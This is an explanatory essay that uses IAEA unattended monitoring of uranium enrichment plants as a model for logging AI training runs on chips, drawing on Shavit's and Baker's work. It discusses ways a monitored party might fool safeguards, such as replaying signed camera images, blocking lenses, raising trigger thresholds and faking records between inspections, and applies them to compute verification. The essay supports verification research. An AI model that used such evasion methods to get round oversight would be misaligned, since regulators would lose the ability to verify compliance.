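# Unattended nuclear monitoring as a model for logging AI training on chips

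## Why would an inspector want a record made while nobody was watching?

Unattended monitoring uses installed equipment to measure or film a facility while no inspector is there. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, relies on it at uranium enrichment plants and many other nuclear sites. Cameras, radiation detectors and seals keep a record between visits, and inspectors review that record later or receive it over a data link.

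In 2023, researchers proposed a similar arrangement for artificial intelligence. The specialised chips that train large AI models would log traces of their work, and an inspector would later use the logs to check whether the owner had followed agreed rules on training. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out one such design and defended its feasibility partly by pointing to the IAEA. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied the nuclear precedent.

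### Enrichment

Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which are isotopes, or forms of one element that differ slightly in mass. Of the two, only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction by itself, and enrichment raises its share. Nearly all commercial reactor fuel contains between 3 and 5 per cent uranium-235, according to the Office of Nuclear Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025). Weapon designers prefer more than 90 per cent.

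Plants usually enrich uranium with gas centrifuges. Operators feed a uranium gas into a cylinder that spins at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. Pipes carry the richer gas forward to the next centrifuge and the poorer gas back to the previous one. Each centrifuge enriches the gas so little that a plant links hundreds or thousands of them into a chain called a cascade. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapons material, and *Gas Centrifuge Technology*, a primer from the Federation of American Scientists, attributes the difference to how the operator connects them.

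A plant that has made reactor fuel has already done most of the work of making weapons uranium. The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, measures this work in separative work units, a standard measure of how much sorting of isotopes a task requires. Making a kilogram of 5 per cent reactor fuel from natural uranium takes 7.29 units, and making a kilogram of 93 per cent weapons uranium takes 202. A plant that starts from reactor fuel instead needs 19.7 kilograms of it for each kilogram of weapons uranium. Making that much fuel takes about 144 units, so the plant can do 71 per cent of the work without breaking a rule.

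By Holdren's figures, one large power reactor needs about 146,000 units of enrichment a year, and a simple gun-type bomb with 50 kilograms of weapons uranium needs about 10,000. Some 2,900 modern commercial centrifuges can supply the reactor. The same centrifuges could enrich enough uranium for roughly 15 such bombs a year, or about 30 of the more efficient implosion type, which needs half as much uranium.

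### Safeguards

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, lets states without nuclear weapons keep a civilian nuclear industry if they accept safeguards, the IAEA's measures for verifying that declared nuclear material does not go into weapons. The resulting agreements follow a template, the IAEA's *Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, usually called by its document number, INFCIRC/153. A state that signs such an agreement accepts safeguards on all the uranium, plutonium and similar material in its peaceful nuclear activities.

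The system starts with the state's own declaration of its nuclear facilities and how much material each one holds. The state also provides design information, such as a plant's layout and the route material takes through it. Inspectors then compare the declarations with what they find. The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes an annual cycle that ends with a formal conclusion about each state. Baker points out that self-reporting is useful even when a state lies, because a detailed false account is easier to disprove than silence.

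How often inspectors come depends on how fast a cheat could move. The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets a "significant quantity" for each material, the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, meaning 20 per cent uranium-235 or more, it is an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. For less enriched uranium it is 75 kilograms. The glossary then estimates how long a prepared state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a weapon:

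| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium oxide and other pure compounds | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Uranium below 20 per cent uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

Inspection intervals are based on estimates like these. Baker gives typical intervals of one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, and reports the criticism that modern centrifuges enrich faster than the planners assumed. The IAEA also makes some short-notice visits to enrichment plants.

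Inspectors are away from most nuclear sites for much of the year. They spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, according to the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, quoted in NEI Magazine. They covered more than 1,300 sites, which averages about 11 days per site, or fewer if the total counts two colleagues on the same trip separately. Enrichment plants may well get more than the average. But an IAEA brochure lists a core group of a little over 275 inspectors for 190 states, which is too few to station permanently at every plant. The United States and the Soviet Union did post monitors to live beside each other's missile assembly plants and watch what came out of the gates, but only at three plants in all.

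The owner also knows when a visit happens, or at least when it has begun, and more visits only partly solve this problem. The glossary's list of concealment methods includes borrowing nuclear material from another facility to fill the gap during the inspection, and replacing missing items with dummies. Two satisfactory visits three months apart are consistent with an honest operator, but also with one who removed something in the first week and put a substitute in its place in the twelfth.

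If a seal and a camera show that nobody has opened a container since January, an inspector in April can rely on the January measurement of its contents instead of repeating it. Safeguards specialists call this continuity of knowledge. According to the IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7*, the instruments supplement inspections but do not replace them, and inspectors check the recorded activity against what the operator declared.

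Operators have reason to dislike both inspectors and cameras, because centrifuge designs are commercially valuable and militarily sensitive. Under the template, the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the agency must avoid undue interference in the running of facilities and protect commercial and industrial secrets. Even so, disagreements, above all about inspectors' access to sensitive areas, delayed a model approach to safeguarding centrifuge plants for more than a decade, until a project in the early 1980s produced one (Walker, 2017, *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*).

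No instrument in a declared plant can reveal an undeclared plant somewhere else. Iraq came close to a weapon in the early 1990s using secret facilities, and governments responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. According to the IAEA, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements had such a protocol in force in 2024. The agency concluded for only 75 of them that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use.

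### Training a large model

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. The developer runs a batch of data through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and computes how to change each weight slightly to reduce the error. This is called computing the gradient, and applying the changes is called a gradient step. Training a large model takes thousands or millions of steps.

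In 2023, Shavit described AI training runs in which hundreds or thousands of specialised chips work together for weeks or months. These chips differ from the ones in a gaming computer chiefly in how fast they exchange data with each other. They need this speed because a large model does not fit in one chip's memory. Developers split the model's weights into shards and store a shard on each chip as a list of millions or billions of values. After every gradient step, the chips update their shards so the next step starts from the latest weights.

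During training, a chip's memory holds part of the current model, and the next step overwrites it. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intervals, mostly so they can resume after a fault. But the developer decides which checkpoints to keep, and an inspector has no reason to assume the set is complete.

What might a rule on training forbid? Shavit lists several properties that a rule could refer to:

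- the total amount of computation in the run
- the content of the data, for instance whether a text collection includes code for breaking into computers
- the training settings, such as how much of the run used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward)
- the finished model's score on tests of dangerous abilities

An inspector cannot tell from outside the building whether a training run is permitted. Permitted and forbidden runs use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. An enrichment plant is at least somewhat easier to check, since a cascade for weapons uranium is piped differently from one for fuel.

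A training run can also be short enough to fit between inspections. DeepMind trained Chinchilla, the language model in Shavit's title, in 2022, using about 5.8 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Shavit converts that into some 6,670 days of work for a single Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, on the generous assumption that the chip always runs at full speed. At that rate, a thousand H100s would finish in a week. An inspector who came once a month could visit before and after the run and find the same chips doing something innocent both times.

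Inspectors can check uranium after the fact by weighing it, counting the containers, and wiping surfaces with a cloth to look for particles that the declarations do not explain. A chip that has moved on to another job keeps no comparable trace of the earlier one unless someone has arranged for it to. The finished weights are also easy to copy without detection, and Shavit notes that a model from a forbidden run could later operate on ordinary consumer hardware.

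### Prover and verifier

In both nuclear monitoring and AI training, a facility can serve a permitted or a forbidden purpose, its owner has legitimate secrets, and the inspector arrives after the event. Shavit calls the two parties the prover and the verifier, terms borrowed from computer science. The prover, such as a company that trains a language model or a state that runs an enrichment plant, must show that it followed the rules. The verifier checks this, as the IAEA does for nuclear material and a national regulator might do for AI.

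Shavit assumes that the prover is what cryptographers call a covert adversary, one that may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. This assumption makes monitoring considerably easier, because monitoring only has to keep a violator from producing a clean record and does not have to physically stop the violation.

How hard it is to make such a record trustworthy depends on who the prover is. A government that oversees companies on its own territory can fine or prosecute them and can require them to keep documents. When one state inspects another, the prover may have a professional hacking service and unlimited time alone with the equipment. Shavit wants the design to work against such a prover too.

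Secrets are also harder to protect than in the nuclear case. A camera in an enrichment hall can film a doorway or a valve without showing the inside of the centrifuge. In AI training, the most informative evidence about a run is the weights and the data, which are also what the developer most wants to protect. The chip proposals therefore rely on four ordinary computer security methods.

Firmware is the software that comes with a device and controls its basic operation. Nvidia once used it to limit how well some of its graphics chips could mine cryptocurrency. In Shavit's design, firmware would do the logging by occasionally freezing the chip for a moment and copying the weights in its memory.

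A hash is a short fingerprint of a body of data. Changing any value in the data changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. Suppose a chip stores only the hash of its weight shard in March. In June the owner hands over what it claims is the March shard, and the verifier hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. A mismatch shows that the owner has handed over different data. Until June the verifier holds only the hash, which is of no value to a spy.

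A digital signature shows who produced a piece of data and that nobody has altered it since. The signer creates it with a private key, a secret number it never shares, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If a chip signs its hash before sending it to a server, the owner cannot edit the hash on the way or pass off one chip's log as another's without being detected. Apple uses signatures for a different purpose, to ensure that its devices run only approved programs.

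Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about which firmware or software it is running. An owner might run its chips for months without any logging, then install the approved firmware the night before an inspection. This is harder to do if the chips had to attest to the approved version months earlier. But the statement is only as trustworthy as the private key and circuits used to produce it, and the owner has physical possession of both.

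For either kind of facility, a designer has to decide where to store the record, how to protect it and how often someone should check it. The owner could tamper with a log kept on the premises, but a log that leaves the premises may reveal secrets. Cryptography, a physical seal or a combination of the two can protect the record. To decide how often to check it, the IAEA can start from its estimates of how long it takes to turn uranium into weapon parts. A training run may end in a week or last for months, so its designer needs another basis for timing the checks.

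## How does the IAEA monitor an enrichment plant between inspections?

Uranium enters and leaves a centrifuge plant in steel cylinders as uranium hexafluoride, a compound that is solid at room temperature and turns into gas when heated. Workers connect a full cylinder to a feed station, which warms it, and the gas flows through pipes into the cascades. The cascades separate the gas into two streams, the product, which is richer in uranium-235, and the tails, which are poorer. Both flow to withdrawal stations, where they solidify in other cylinders. Workers weigh these cylinders, sample some, and store or ship them.

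The centrifuges are in separate cascade halls, which operators guard closely. The equipment therefore mostly monitors the cylinders in the feed and withdrawal areas, or the gas in the pipes between those areas and the cascades.

*Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) models three plants, the largest of which could do 9 million separative work units a year. By Holdren's figures, that would supply about 60 large reactors. In a year this plant empties 2,070 feed cylinders and fills 954 with product and 1,908 with tails, or 13 to 14 cylinders a day in all. Each product cylinder holds about 1.4 tonnes of uranium. At 5 per cent enrichment, a single unrecorded product cylinder would contain about 69 kilograms of uranium-235, close to the 75 kilograms that the IAEA treats as a significant quantity.

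Boyer and colleagues describe three ways in which an operator could cheat:

- enrich uranium beyond the declared level, in the worst case to weapons grade
- remove some of the declared uranium
- feed in undeclared cylinders and take out undeclared product, to enrich it further somewhere else

Safeguards specialists call the last of these excess production. It is hard to detect because the operator leaves the extra feed, product and tails out of the books, so the books still balance.

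### Weighing the cylinders

The operator tracks how much uranium enters and leaves the plant by weighing each cylinder on an accountancy scale. Load cells, which are sensors that turn force into an electrical signal, also weigh the cylinder at its station while it empties or fills. The operator owns both the scale and the load cells.

Inspectors check the account by measuring a random selection of cylinders. Boyer and colleagues put the random error of a scale at 0.05 per cent. Enrichment is harder to measure than weight. An instrument that measures radiation through the cylinder wall has a random error of about 4 per cent for product and 20 per cent for tails. Laboratory analysis of a sample reduces the error for product to 0.1 per cent, but collecting and analysing samples takes time and money. The IAEA has a method called COMPUCEA that avoids shipping samples to a distant laboratory.

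A plant's uranium accounts never balance exactly, even when no material is missing, because measurements are imprecise. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 0.2 per cent (one standard deviation). The largest plant in the model takes in about 118,000 kilograms of uranium-235 a year, so its uncertainty is 236 kilograms, or more than three significant quantities. The smallest plant has one-eighteenth of the capacity, and its uncertainty is only 13 kilograms. The operator of a large plant could in principle remove enough uranium for a bomb, and inspectors could not distinguish the loss from measurement error.

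Larger plants also require more measurements. To have a 50% chance of detecting a diversion, inspectors would have to make 72 measurements a year at the smallest plant and 1,284 at the largest. For a 20% chance, which Boyer and colleagues use for states that have accepted the Additional Protocol, inspectors would still have to make 457 a year at the largest plant.

Boyer and colleagues considered using the operator's own instruments for some of this work. Their system would read the accountancy scales automatically and compare the readings with those from the load cells, so a false weight would have to appear in both to escape detection. However, load cell data also show how fast gas moves through the plant, which operators regard as proprietary. The IAEA would also still need to know that the cylinder at the station was the one that had been on the scale.

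That system was only a proposal in 2010, but automatic checking of cylinders has since moved closer to use. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the United States has handed over an unattended station that determines the enrichment and mass of uranium-235 in a cylinder.

### Measuring enrichment in a pipe

In 2015 the IAEA developed an online enrichment monitor, which measures the gas as it flows into or out of the cascades. The monitor has a gamma-ray detector, a pressure sensor and a temperature sensor.

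Uranium-235 emits gamma rays with a characteristic energy of about 186 kiloelectronvolts. A sodium iodide crystal next to the pipe detects these gamma rays, and the number detected each second rises with the number of uranium-235 atoms in the pipe. The count alone does not give the enrichment, because a dense gas of natural uranium can produce as many gamma rays as a thin gas of enriched uranium. Calculating the enrichment also requires the total amount of uranium in the pipe.

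Pressure and temperature supply this. At low pressure, the number of gas molecules in a given volume is proportional to the pressure divided by the absolute temperature, and each molecule of uranium hexafluoride contains one uranium atom. Dividing the amount of uranium-235 by the total amount of uranium gives:

E = K × (C − B) × T ÷ P

Here E is the enrichment, C is the gamma count rate, B is the background count from other uranium nearby, T is the absolute temperature and P is the pressure. K is a constant that depends on the pipe and the position of the detector, and technicians find it by calibration.

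If the operator doubles the pressure without changing the enrichment, the count above background doubles and E stays the same. If the count rises while pressure and temperature stay constant, the enrichment has risen. The monitor corrects for temperature because warming the gas from 20 to 25 degrees Celsius at constant pressure lowers its density by 1.7 per cent. Without the correction, it would report uranium enriched to 5 per cent as 4.9 per cent.

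The monitor can store its results or send them to IAEA headquarters as it produces them. It is well suited to catching an operator who enriches uranium too far, at least in the pipes where the IAEA has installed it. It is much less useful against excess production, because an operator who feeds in undeclared natural uranium and makes ordinary reactor fuel from it does not change the enrichment in the pipe. To catch that, the monitor would have to measure how much gas had passed, and in 2010 Boyer and colleagues wrote that engineers had tried for years without success to develop an unobtrusive flow meter.

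Continuous measurement should also reduce the number of samples inspectors take. In the model by Boyer and colleagues, combining an enrichment monitor with the operator's scales reduces the laboratory samples needed at the largest plant from 356 a year to 58.

The IAEA first used the monitor at the Natanz plant in Iran in January 2016 and planned to introduce it gradually in other countries. Inspectors can no longer check the monitor at Natanz. In June 2026, Iran was blocking field verification everywhere except the Bushehr power plant, according to the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

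### Seals

A seal shows whether anyone has opened something. An inspector might pass a wire through the cover of a cylinder's valve and join the ends inside a small metal cap. Anyone who opens the valve must cut the wire or break the cap.

The metal cap is the IAEA's oldest and most common seal. Each one has a number and unique markings on its inner surfaces, which staff record before they issue it. At the next inspection, the inspector replaces the seal and takes the old one back to headquarters, where staff compare its markings with the record. In 2016 the IAEA was distributing and checking about 16,000 a year. A newer passive seal, which inspectors can check on the spot, is gradually replacing the metal cap.

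The COBRA seal uses a cable with many optical fibres. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, which creates a pattern that a camera can photograph when light shines through the cable. An inspector later takes a second photograph and compares it with the first.

Unlike the other two kinds of seal, an electronic seal shows when someone broke it. It sends pulses of light around a fibre-optic loop at short intervals and stores the date, time and duration of every opening in encrypted memory. The operator can therefore open and close the seal without an inspector present, and inspectors later compare the recorded openings with the declared activities. The IAEA described its Electronic Optical Sealing System in 2016. By mid-2025 it had begun to replace that system with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, which it had installed at eight facilities in four states.

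Seals work well on full cylinders awaiting sampling or shipment but are much less convenient on cylinders in use. Curtis (2015), in *Radiation-Triggered Surveillance for UF6 Monitoring*, points out that an inspector would have to be on site whenever workers attached or detached a cylinder, or the plant would have to wait for one. In a model approach issued in 2006, the IAEA recommended sealing all full and empty cylinders but acknowledged that this could burden both the agency and the operator at a large plant. Operator-applied seals would avoid the delay, but Curtis thinks they work best under camera surveillance.

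### Cameras

A camera in the feed and withdrawal area can show when each cylinder arrives, which station it goes to and when it leaves. Curtis argues that this would prevent an operator from bringing in undeclared cylinders while inspectors are away. The pictures cannot show how much uranium a cylinder contains, and they do not always show whether workers have connected it to the pipes, so the IAEA would still need the operator's declarations.

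The cameras take still pictures at intervals. Stills save battery power and are easier to process and analyse than film, according to Gabor Hadfi, who led the IAEA surveillance team in 2016. The interval ranges from one second to ten minutes or more, depending on how quickly someone could carry out the activity the camera is meant to detect. The IAEA takes pictures more often in an enrichment plant than in a store, where moving material may require a crane and will show up even in widely spaced pictures.

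Storage used to limit surveillance more than it does now. By 1978 the IAEA's main surveillance system was a pair of Minolta home-movie cameras. Richter's *Containment and Surveillance* says the later models held 7,200 frames. To last through a three-month absence, the example Richter uses, a camera could take only one picture every 18 minutes.

A modern camera that takes a picture every second produces about 7.8 million in three months, so software first selects images for inspectors to review. Inspectors mark regions of interest in the camera's view, and the software picks out the images in which the pixels in those regions change. The camera can also use such changes as a trigger and record only when something moves, which Richter reports can reduce the number of images by a factor of up to 20. When triggered, the camera also saves between 8 and 128 pictures from just before the event,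 which it keeps in temporary memory until then.

More recently, the IAEA has used deep learning to find relevant objects in the images. By mid-2025 it had authorised the method at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The IAEA says the software has substantially reduced the time inspectors spend on review.

Motion triggers work well in a locked store, where almost nothing moves, but poorly in the feed and withdrawal area, where people and equipment pass all day. Curtis found that the IAEA's motion-triggered cameras were generating thousands of review files a month in these areas. He proposed simple radiation detectors as an additional trigger, because they would respond to a cylinder of uranium but not to a worker walking past. A new, empty cylinder would not set off the detector when it arrived, but it would when it left full. A separate camera on a timer would help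 resolve any discrepancy. In 2015, Curtis knew of no enrichment plant with such a system.

Cameras also need power and light, and the operator usually controls the lighting. A parked vehicle or a knock from equipment can spoil the view. Curtis recommends two sets of cameras with overlapping views, separate cables and separate power supplies, though a long blackout would still disable both sets.

Commercial secrecy restricts where the IAEA can put cameras. It needs special permission to install one in a cascade hall. It does not need that permission in the feed and withdrawal areas, but operators may still object to a camera that shows everything their staff do. By 2015 the IAEA had cameras in the feed and withdrawal area at Natanz, and limited surveillance even inside the cascade halls at Resende in Brazil.

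### Collecting the records

Inspectors can collect camera images and instrument measurements during a visit, or equipment in the facility can send them to headquarters or a regional office by remote data transmission. The IAEA collects data remotely from cameras, radiation sensors and on-site computers, and inspectors can also read electronic seals remotely. The connection also shows whether the equipment is working properly, so technicians can respond before a fault causes a long gap in the record.

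The IAEA monitored 165 facilities by remote data transmission in 2023, up from 159 the year before and about one in eight of all the sites under safeguards. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* lists wider remote monitoring among its development goals. Enrichment plants may be difficult to monitor this way. Curtis expected operators to resist sending pictures off site and thought inspectors would probably have to review them at the plant.

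When a plant transmits data to the IAEA less often, more cylinders can go unmeasured after a complete failure. Boyer and colleagues estimated that at the largest plant they considered, one failure would leave 40 feed cylinders unmeasured with weekly transmission and 173 with monthly transmission. The number of unmeasured cylinders is the flow through the plant multiplied by the time between transmissions.

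They also discuss a compromise for operators who worry about leaks. The equipment would send only a coloured status signal each day:

- green when everything works
- yellow for a partial failure that leaves enough data to check the material balance
- orange when all data for one or two of the three streams (feed, product and tails) are missing
- red when the IAEA can no longer verify any stream

The detailed data would follow less often. This would keep the plant's daily operations private, but inspectors could not confirm from a green light alone that the equipment had taken its measurements.

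The main types of equipment differ in how they record and in how the IAEA obtains the result:

| Equipment and date of description | What it records, and when | Storage and collection |
|---|---|---|
| Next Generation Surveillance System camera (2016) | A picture every second to every ten minutes or more, or after a trigger | On site; inspectors review it there or receive it remotely |
| Metal cap seal (2016) | Physical signs of opening, with no time | In the seal; inspectors take it to headquarters |
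| COBRA fibre-optic seal (2016) | A change in its optical pattern, with no time | In the seal; inspectors photograph it on site |
| Electronic Optical Sealing System (2016) | Date, time and duration of each opening | Encrypted memory; inspectors can read it remotely |
| Online enrichment monitor (2015) | Enrichment of the gas, continuously | In the device, or sent to headquarters |
| Operator's load cells (2010) | Cylinder weight during feeding or withdrawal | Operator's system; automatic sharing was a proposal |
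| Mobile neutron detector for spent-fuel casks (2016) | Radiation from the cask during transport | In the device, for up to eight weeks on battery power |

The surveillance camera also has a battery that keeps it running for extended periods if the plant's power fails. The IAEA reports that its digital cameras, measurement systems and electronic seals exceeded 99.9 per cent availability in the year to June 2025.

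The agency maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras and verified 26,000 seals in 2023, compared with 1,414 cameras and 25,600 seals in 2022. The number of cameras has barely changed since 2016, when it was just over 1,400.

These totals cover every kind of nuclear facility. Unattended equipment is best suited to reactors and spent fuel stores, where a few large, highly radioactive objects move along known routes. In Canadian-type reactors, which can replace fuel several times a day, detectors count each bundle as it leaves the core. At stores, the IAEA can scan the weld on a container with a laser and compare it with an earlier scan, or surround a group of containers with a laser curtain that detects anyone who enters. The neutron detector in the table travels with spent fuel.

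The IAEA's routine tools at enrichment plants are simpler: seals on stored cylinders, weighing, samples, operator declarations and short-notice visits. It added cameras and online monitors more recently and, as far as the published record shows, not at every plant. Its decades of experience with unattended equipment therefore come mostly from facilities that are less busy than enrichment plants and have fewer commercial secrets.

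### Inspections and the mailbox

The intervals that Baker reports are the IAEA's timeliness goals, the times within which the agency aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity. They are one month for highly enriched uranium and plutonium in fresh form, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and twelve months for natural and low-enriched uranium. The agency invoked its timeliness goal in Iran in July 2025 (IAEA, 2026).

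The inspection schedule depends on these goals and on the IAEA's estimate of how long a particular state would need to obtain weapons material by each possible route. The IAEA checks routes that would take two years or less more often and more intensively. By mid-2025 it had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states, and in almost all of them the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell.

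A plant that makes only reactor fuel falls under the one-year goal for its declared material. Because the plant could switch to making highly enriched uranium between visits, inspectors also need access at unpredictable times. The Hexapartite Safeguards Project settled the terms of this access in 1983. Inspectors may enter the cascade halls at very short notice, with plant staff escorting them along an agreed route. They can look for changes in the pipework without studying the centrifuges.

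This was a compromise. Curtis writes that it did not provide for measuring gas flow inside the cascades or monitoring the boundary of the halls, and that it had no clear provisions against excess production. The negotiators thought that checks on cylinders and surprise visits would be a sufficient deterrent at plants with a capacity below 2 million separative work units a year, but some newer plants are far larger.

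The IAEA has tried to cover the time between scheduled inspections with random ones and with the mailbox, a secure database in which the operator declares cylinder movements almost as they happen. An entry can include the cylinder's number and location, its empty weight, and the mass of uranium and uranium-235 inside. The system adds the time, and nobody can alter the entry afterwards. Later, an inspector arrives at short notice, chooses some cylinders and compares them with their entries.

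A mailbox entry, like a hash stored on a chip, fixes the operator's account before the operator knows what an inspector will check. Suppose a site has 20 cylinders, one of them with a false entry, and the inspector measures 5 at random. The chance of finding the false one is 25 per cent. If the operator falsifies one entry before each of six such inspections, the chance of being caught at least once rises to 82 per cent. An operator who knew the inspector's choice in advance could make sure that the entries for those 5 cylinders were correct.

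An operator who brings in an undeclared cylinder will not enter it in the mailbox. One of the inspectors' main tasks on a short-notice visit is to count the cylinders in the process area and compare the count with the declarations, but this can reveal an undeclared cylinder only if it is there when they arrive. Curtis argues for cameras because he considers the visits too infrequent to replace continuous monitoring.

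Unannounced inspections are even less effective against an operator who switches a large plant to making weapons-grade uranium. Boyer and colleagues conclude that they work only if the plant would need some 20 to 30 days to make a significant quantity, and only a small plant is likely to be that slow. By Holdren's figures, it takes about 5,400 separative work units to turn natural uranium into 93 per cent enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The largest plant in Boyer and colleagues' model does almost 25,000 units a day, so the enrichment work would take about five hours at full capacity, plus the time needed to re-pipe the cascades and for the gas to work through them. Boyer and colleagues therefore recommend unattended instruments for large plants, with four to seven unannounced inspections a year to take samples and check the instruments for faults and tampering.

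## How are the IAEA's records protected, and what happens if a state keeps them?

Most of the IAEA's instruments stay for months in a building that belongs to the party they monitor. Plant staff can unplug a camera or drill into its housing while no inspector is there. The IAEA designs the equipment so that an inspector can detect tampering afterwards, but this works only if the inspector can return to the equipment and its recordings. In February 2021, Iran stopped allowing inspectors this access for part of its nuclear programme.

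### From the sensor to the inspector

The electronics that turn a sensor's signal into data sit in a tamper-indicating enclosure, a housing that is visibly damaged if someone cuts, drills or forces it. Some plastic enclosures have swirls of colour in the material, so a patch over a drilled hole would interrupt the pattern. One method for metal containers detects plugged holes and redone welds by inducing small electric currents, called eddy currents, in the metal. These repairs change how the metal responds.

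An intact seal on a container's door proves little if someone has got in through the back panel. *Containment and Surveillance: An Overview* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2013) says that the container is as important as its seal, and that containers were still not getting enough attention. The IAEA had one approved design of cabinet for its instruments, but for nuclear material it often has to seal containers that the plant chose and owns.

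A good seal has a feature that nobody can reproduce, even with another seal of the same model. The scratches inside the IAEA's metal cap and the cut fibres of the COBRA seal are random. Flakes of hematite, a shiny iron mineral, are also scattered randomly in clear acrylic, where they reflect light in a pattern that an inspector can check on the spot. For some underwater containers of spent fuel, inspectors send ultrasonic pulses through a sealing bolt and compare the echoes with those they recorded when they fitted it.

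The laboratory has to examine the wire of a returned metal seal as well as the cap, because someone could cut the wire and splice it back together without touching the cap. In 2013, researchers were still investigating an instrument that would detect such repairs.

An electronic seal logs any opening of its case or the fibre-optic loop. The Electronic Optical Sealing System keeps its security-critical parts in an inner compartment and its batteries and connectors in an outer one, so it can be repaired without exposing the logging electronics. In 1998 the IAEA asked for seals that could store 1,000 time-stamped events. The older VACOSS seal, which the IAEA began to retire in 2006, could store ten.

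The IAEA also requires unattended instruments to authenticate their data before the data leave the enclosure. Authentication attaches cryptographic proof that the data came from that instrument and that nobody has changed them. Keith Tolk explained this rule at an October 2002 workshop at Brookhaven National Laboratory, summarized in *Standardization and Integration of Unattended and Remote Monitoring Systems*. Downstream equipment, such as the computer that collects the data, can then be an ordinary commercial product, because an inspector checking the data would detect any change made there. If a sensor cannot authenticate its own output, the cable carrying it needs protection along its whole length. In 2013 this meant running the cable through a metal pipe that an inspector had to check for damage, and Sandia wanted a better method.

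An instrument can authenticate data with a secret key that it shares with the verifier, as the Electronic Optical Sealing System did, but then anyone who can check the data can also forge it. Digital signatures avoid this problem. According to Tolk, the IAEA preferred public keys because it could then check data anywhere without exposing the signing key. But signatures need more computing power, and participants in the Brookhaven workshop disagreed about whether small battery-powered devices could produce them.

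A record can be misleading even if its signature is valid. An operator could copy signed pictures taken when the hall was quiet and feed them into the line a week later, when it was busy. To expose this, the signed data must include the time or a running number, and the clock needs protection too. Someone could also hold a photograph of an empty hall in front of the lens, and the camera would sign the resulting image. If a camera records only when triggered, an operator might try to raise the threshold so that nothing triggers it. The workshop concluded that trigger signals needed authentication as well.

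Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the data, which mostly benefits the state. Tony Capel, another speaker at Brookhaven, observed that the demand for authentication comes mainly from the IAEA, while the demand for confidentiality comes mainly from its member states.

Equipment must also be able to store data between inspectors' visits and survive a power cut, whether accidental or deliberate. The guidelines under discussion in 2002 called for enough storage for 100 days, slightly more than a three-month absence, and batteries that would last at least three hours at reduced operation so that the computers could shut down properly. Once the batteries run out, recording stops, and the inspector finds a gap in the record at the next visit.

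### Who owns and services the equipment

The safeguards agreement for European Union states without nuclear weapons allows the IAEA to install its own surveillance equipment and apply its own seals, but, as Richter notes, only if the detailed arrangements with the state provide for it. The inspectorate services the equipment, so it needs access to the site for every repair and memory card change.

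Participants at Brookhaven pointed out that the IAEA's own cameras, seals and other devices may wait for months in a member state before they come under the agency's control, and someone could alter them in that time. Tolk described a way to compare the firmware in a field device with that in a trusted one. The IAEA also required outside specialists to look for weaknesses in its security systems, though in 2002 it did not yet fully enforce this requirement. Marius Stein, who spoke on cryptographic keys, thought that people and procedures were more likely to be the weak point than the mathematics. He questioned whether the agency could rely on employees who were citizens of the country under inspection.

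Plant staff can operate monitoring equipment without access to its results. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, installed an unattended measuring station at a French fuel factory. Workers place each finished fuel assembly in the station, start the measurement and take the assembly out half an hour later, but only inspectors can open the stored data.

Sometimes more than one party has a right to the pictures. The Next Generation Surveillance System camera has four separate channels, each with its own triggers and picture interval, so that each inspectorate can have its own data set. A public key lets a partner check the data without being able to forge them. According to Sandia, an operator who accepts transmission after an agreed delay wants assurance that nobody will change the delay later. Operators may also fear that a remote connection for repairing the IAEA's software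 could give someone access to the plant's own computers.

### A seal is not a lock

Nearly all the measures described so far reveal interference but do little to stop it. Wire cutters, for example, can open a metal seal in a second. In December 2021 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, presented a new camera for use in Iran and said that nobody could tamper with it, because it would be under seal and the seal would register any opening (Xinhua, 2021). His reason supports only a weaker claim, that the IAEA would be able to tell if someone opened or smashed the camera.

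The IAEA could detect tampering once an inspector had checked the equipment or the equipment had sent an alarm. A metal seal in a locked building would not deter tampering if no inspector ever returned to collect it.

According to Richter, seals and cameras are meant to register anomalies rather than diversions. A seal may break because someone stole uranium or because a forklift hit it, and either way the inspector can no longer rely on the earlier measurement of the contents. Even an unexplained gap in monitoring is therefore a finding, because the agency has to withdraw a conclusion it could previously support.

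If a state keeps the records for a cylinder of uranium, inspectors can measure the cylinder again, apply a new seal and start a new record from that day. This doesn't work for past activity that left nothing to measure. If a workshop made centrifuge parts for three months without a camera and then shipped them elsewhere, an inspector who arrived in the fourth month would find no parts to count.

### Memory cards under two seals

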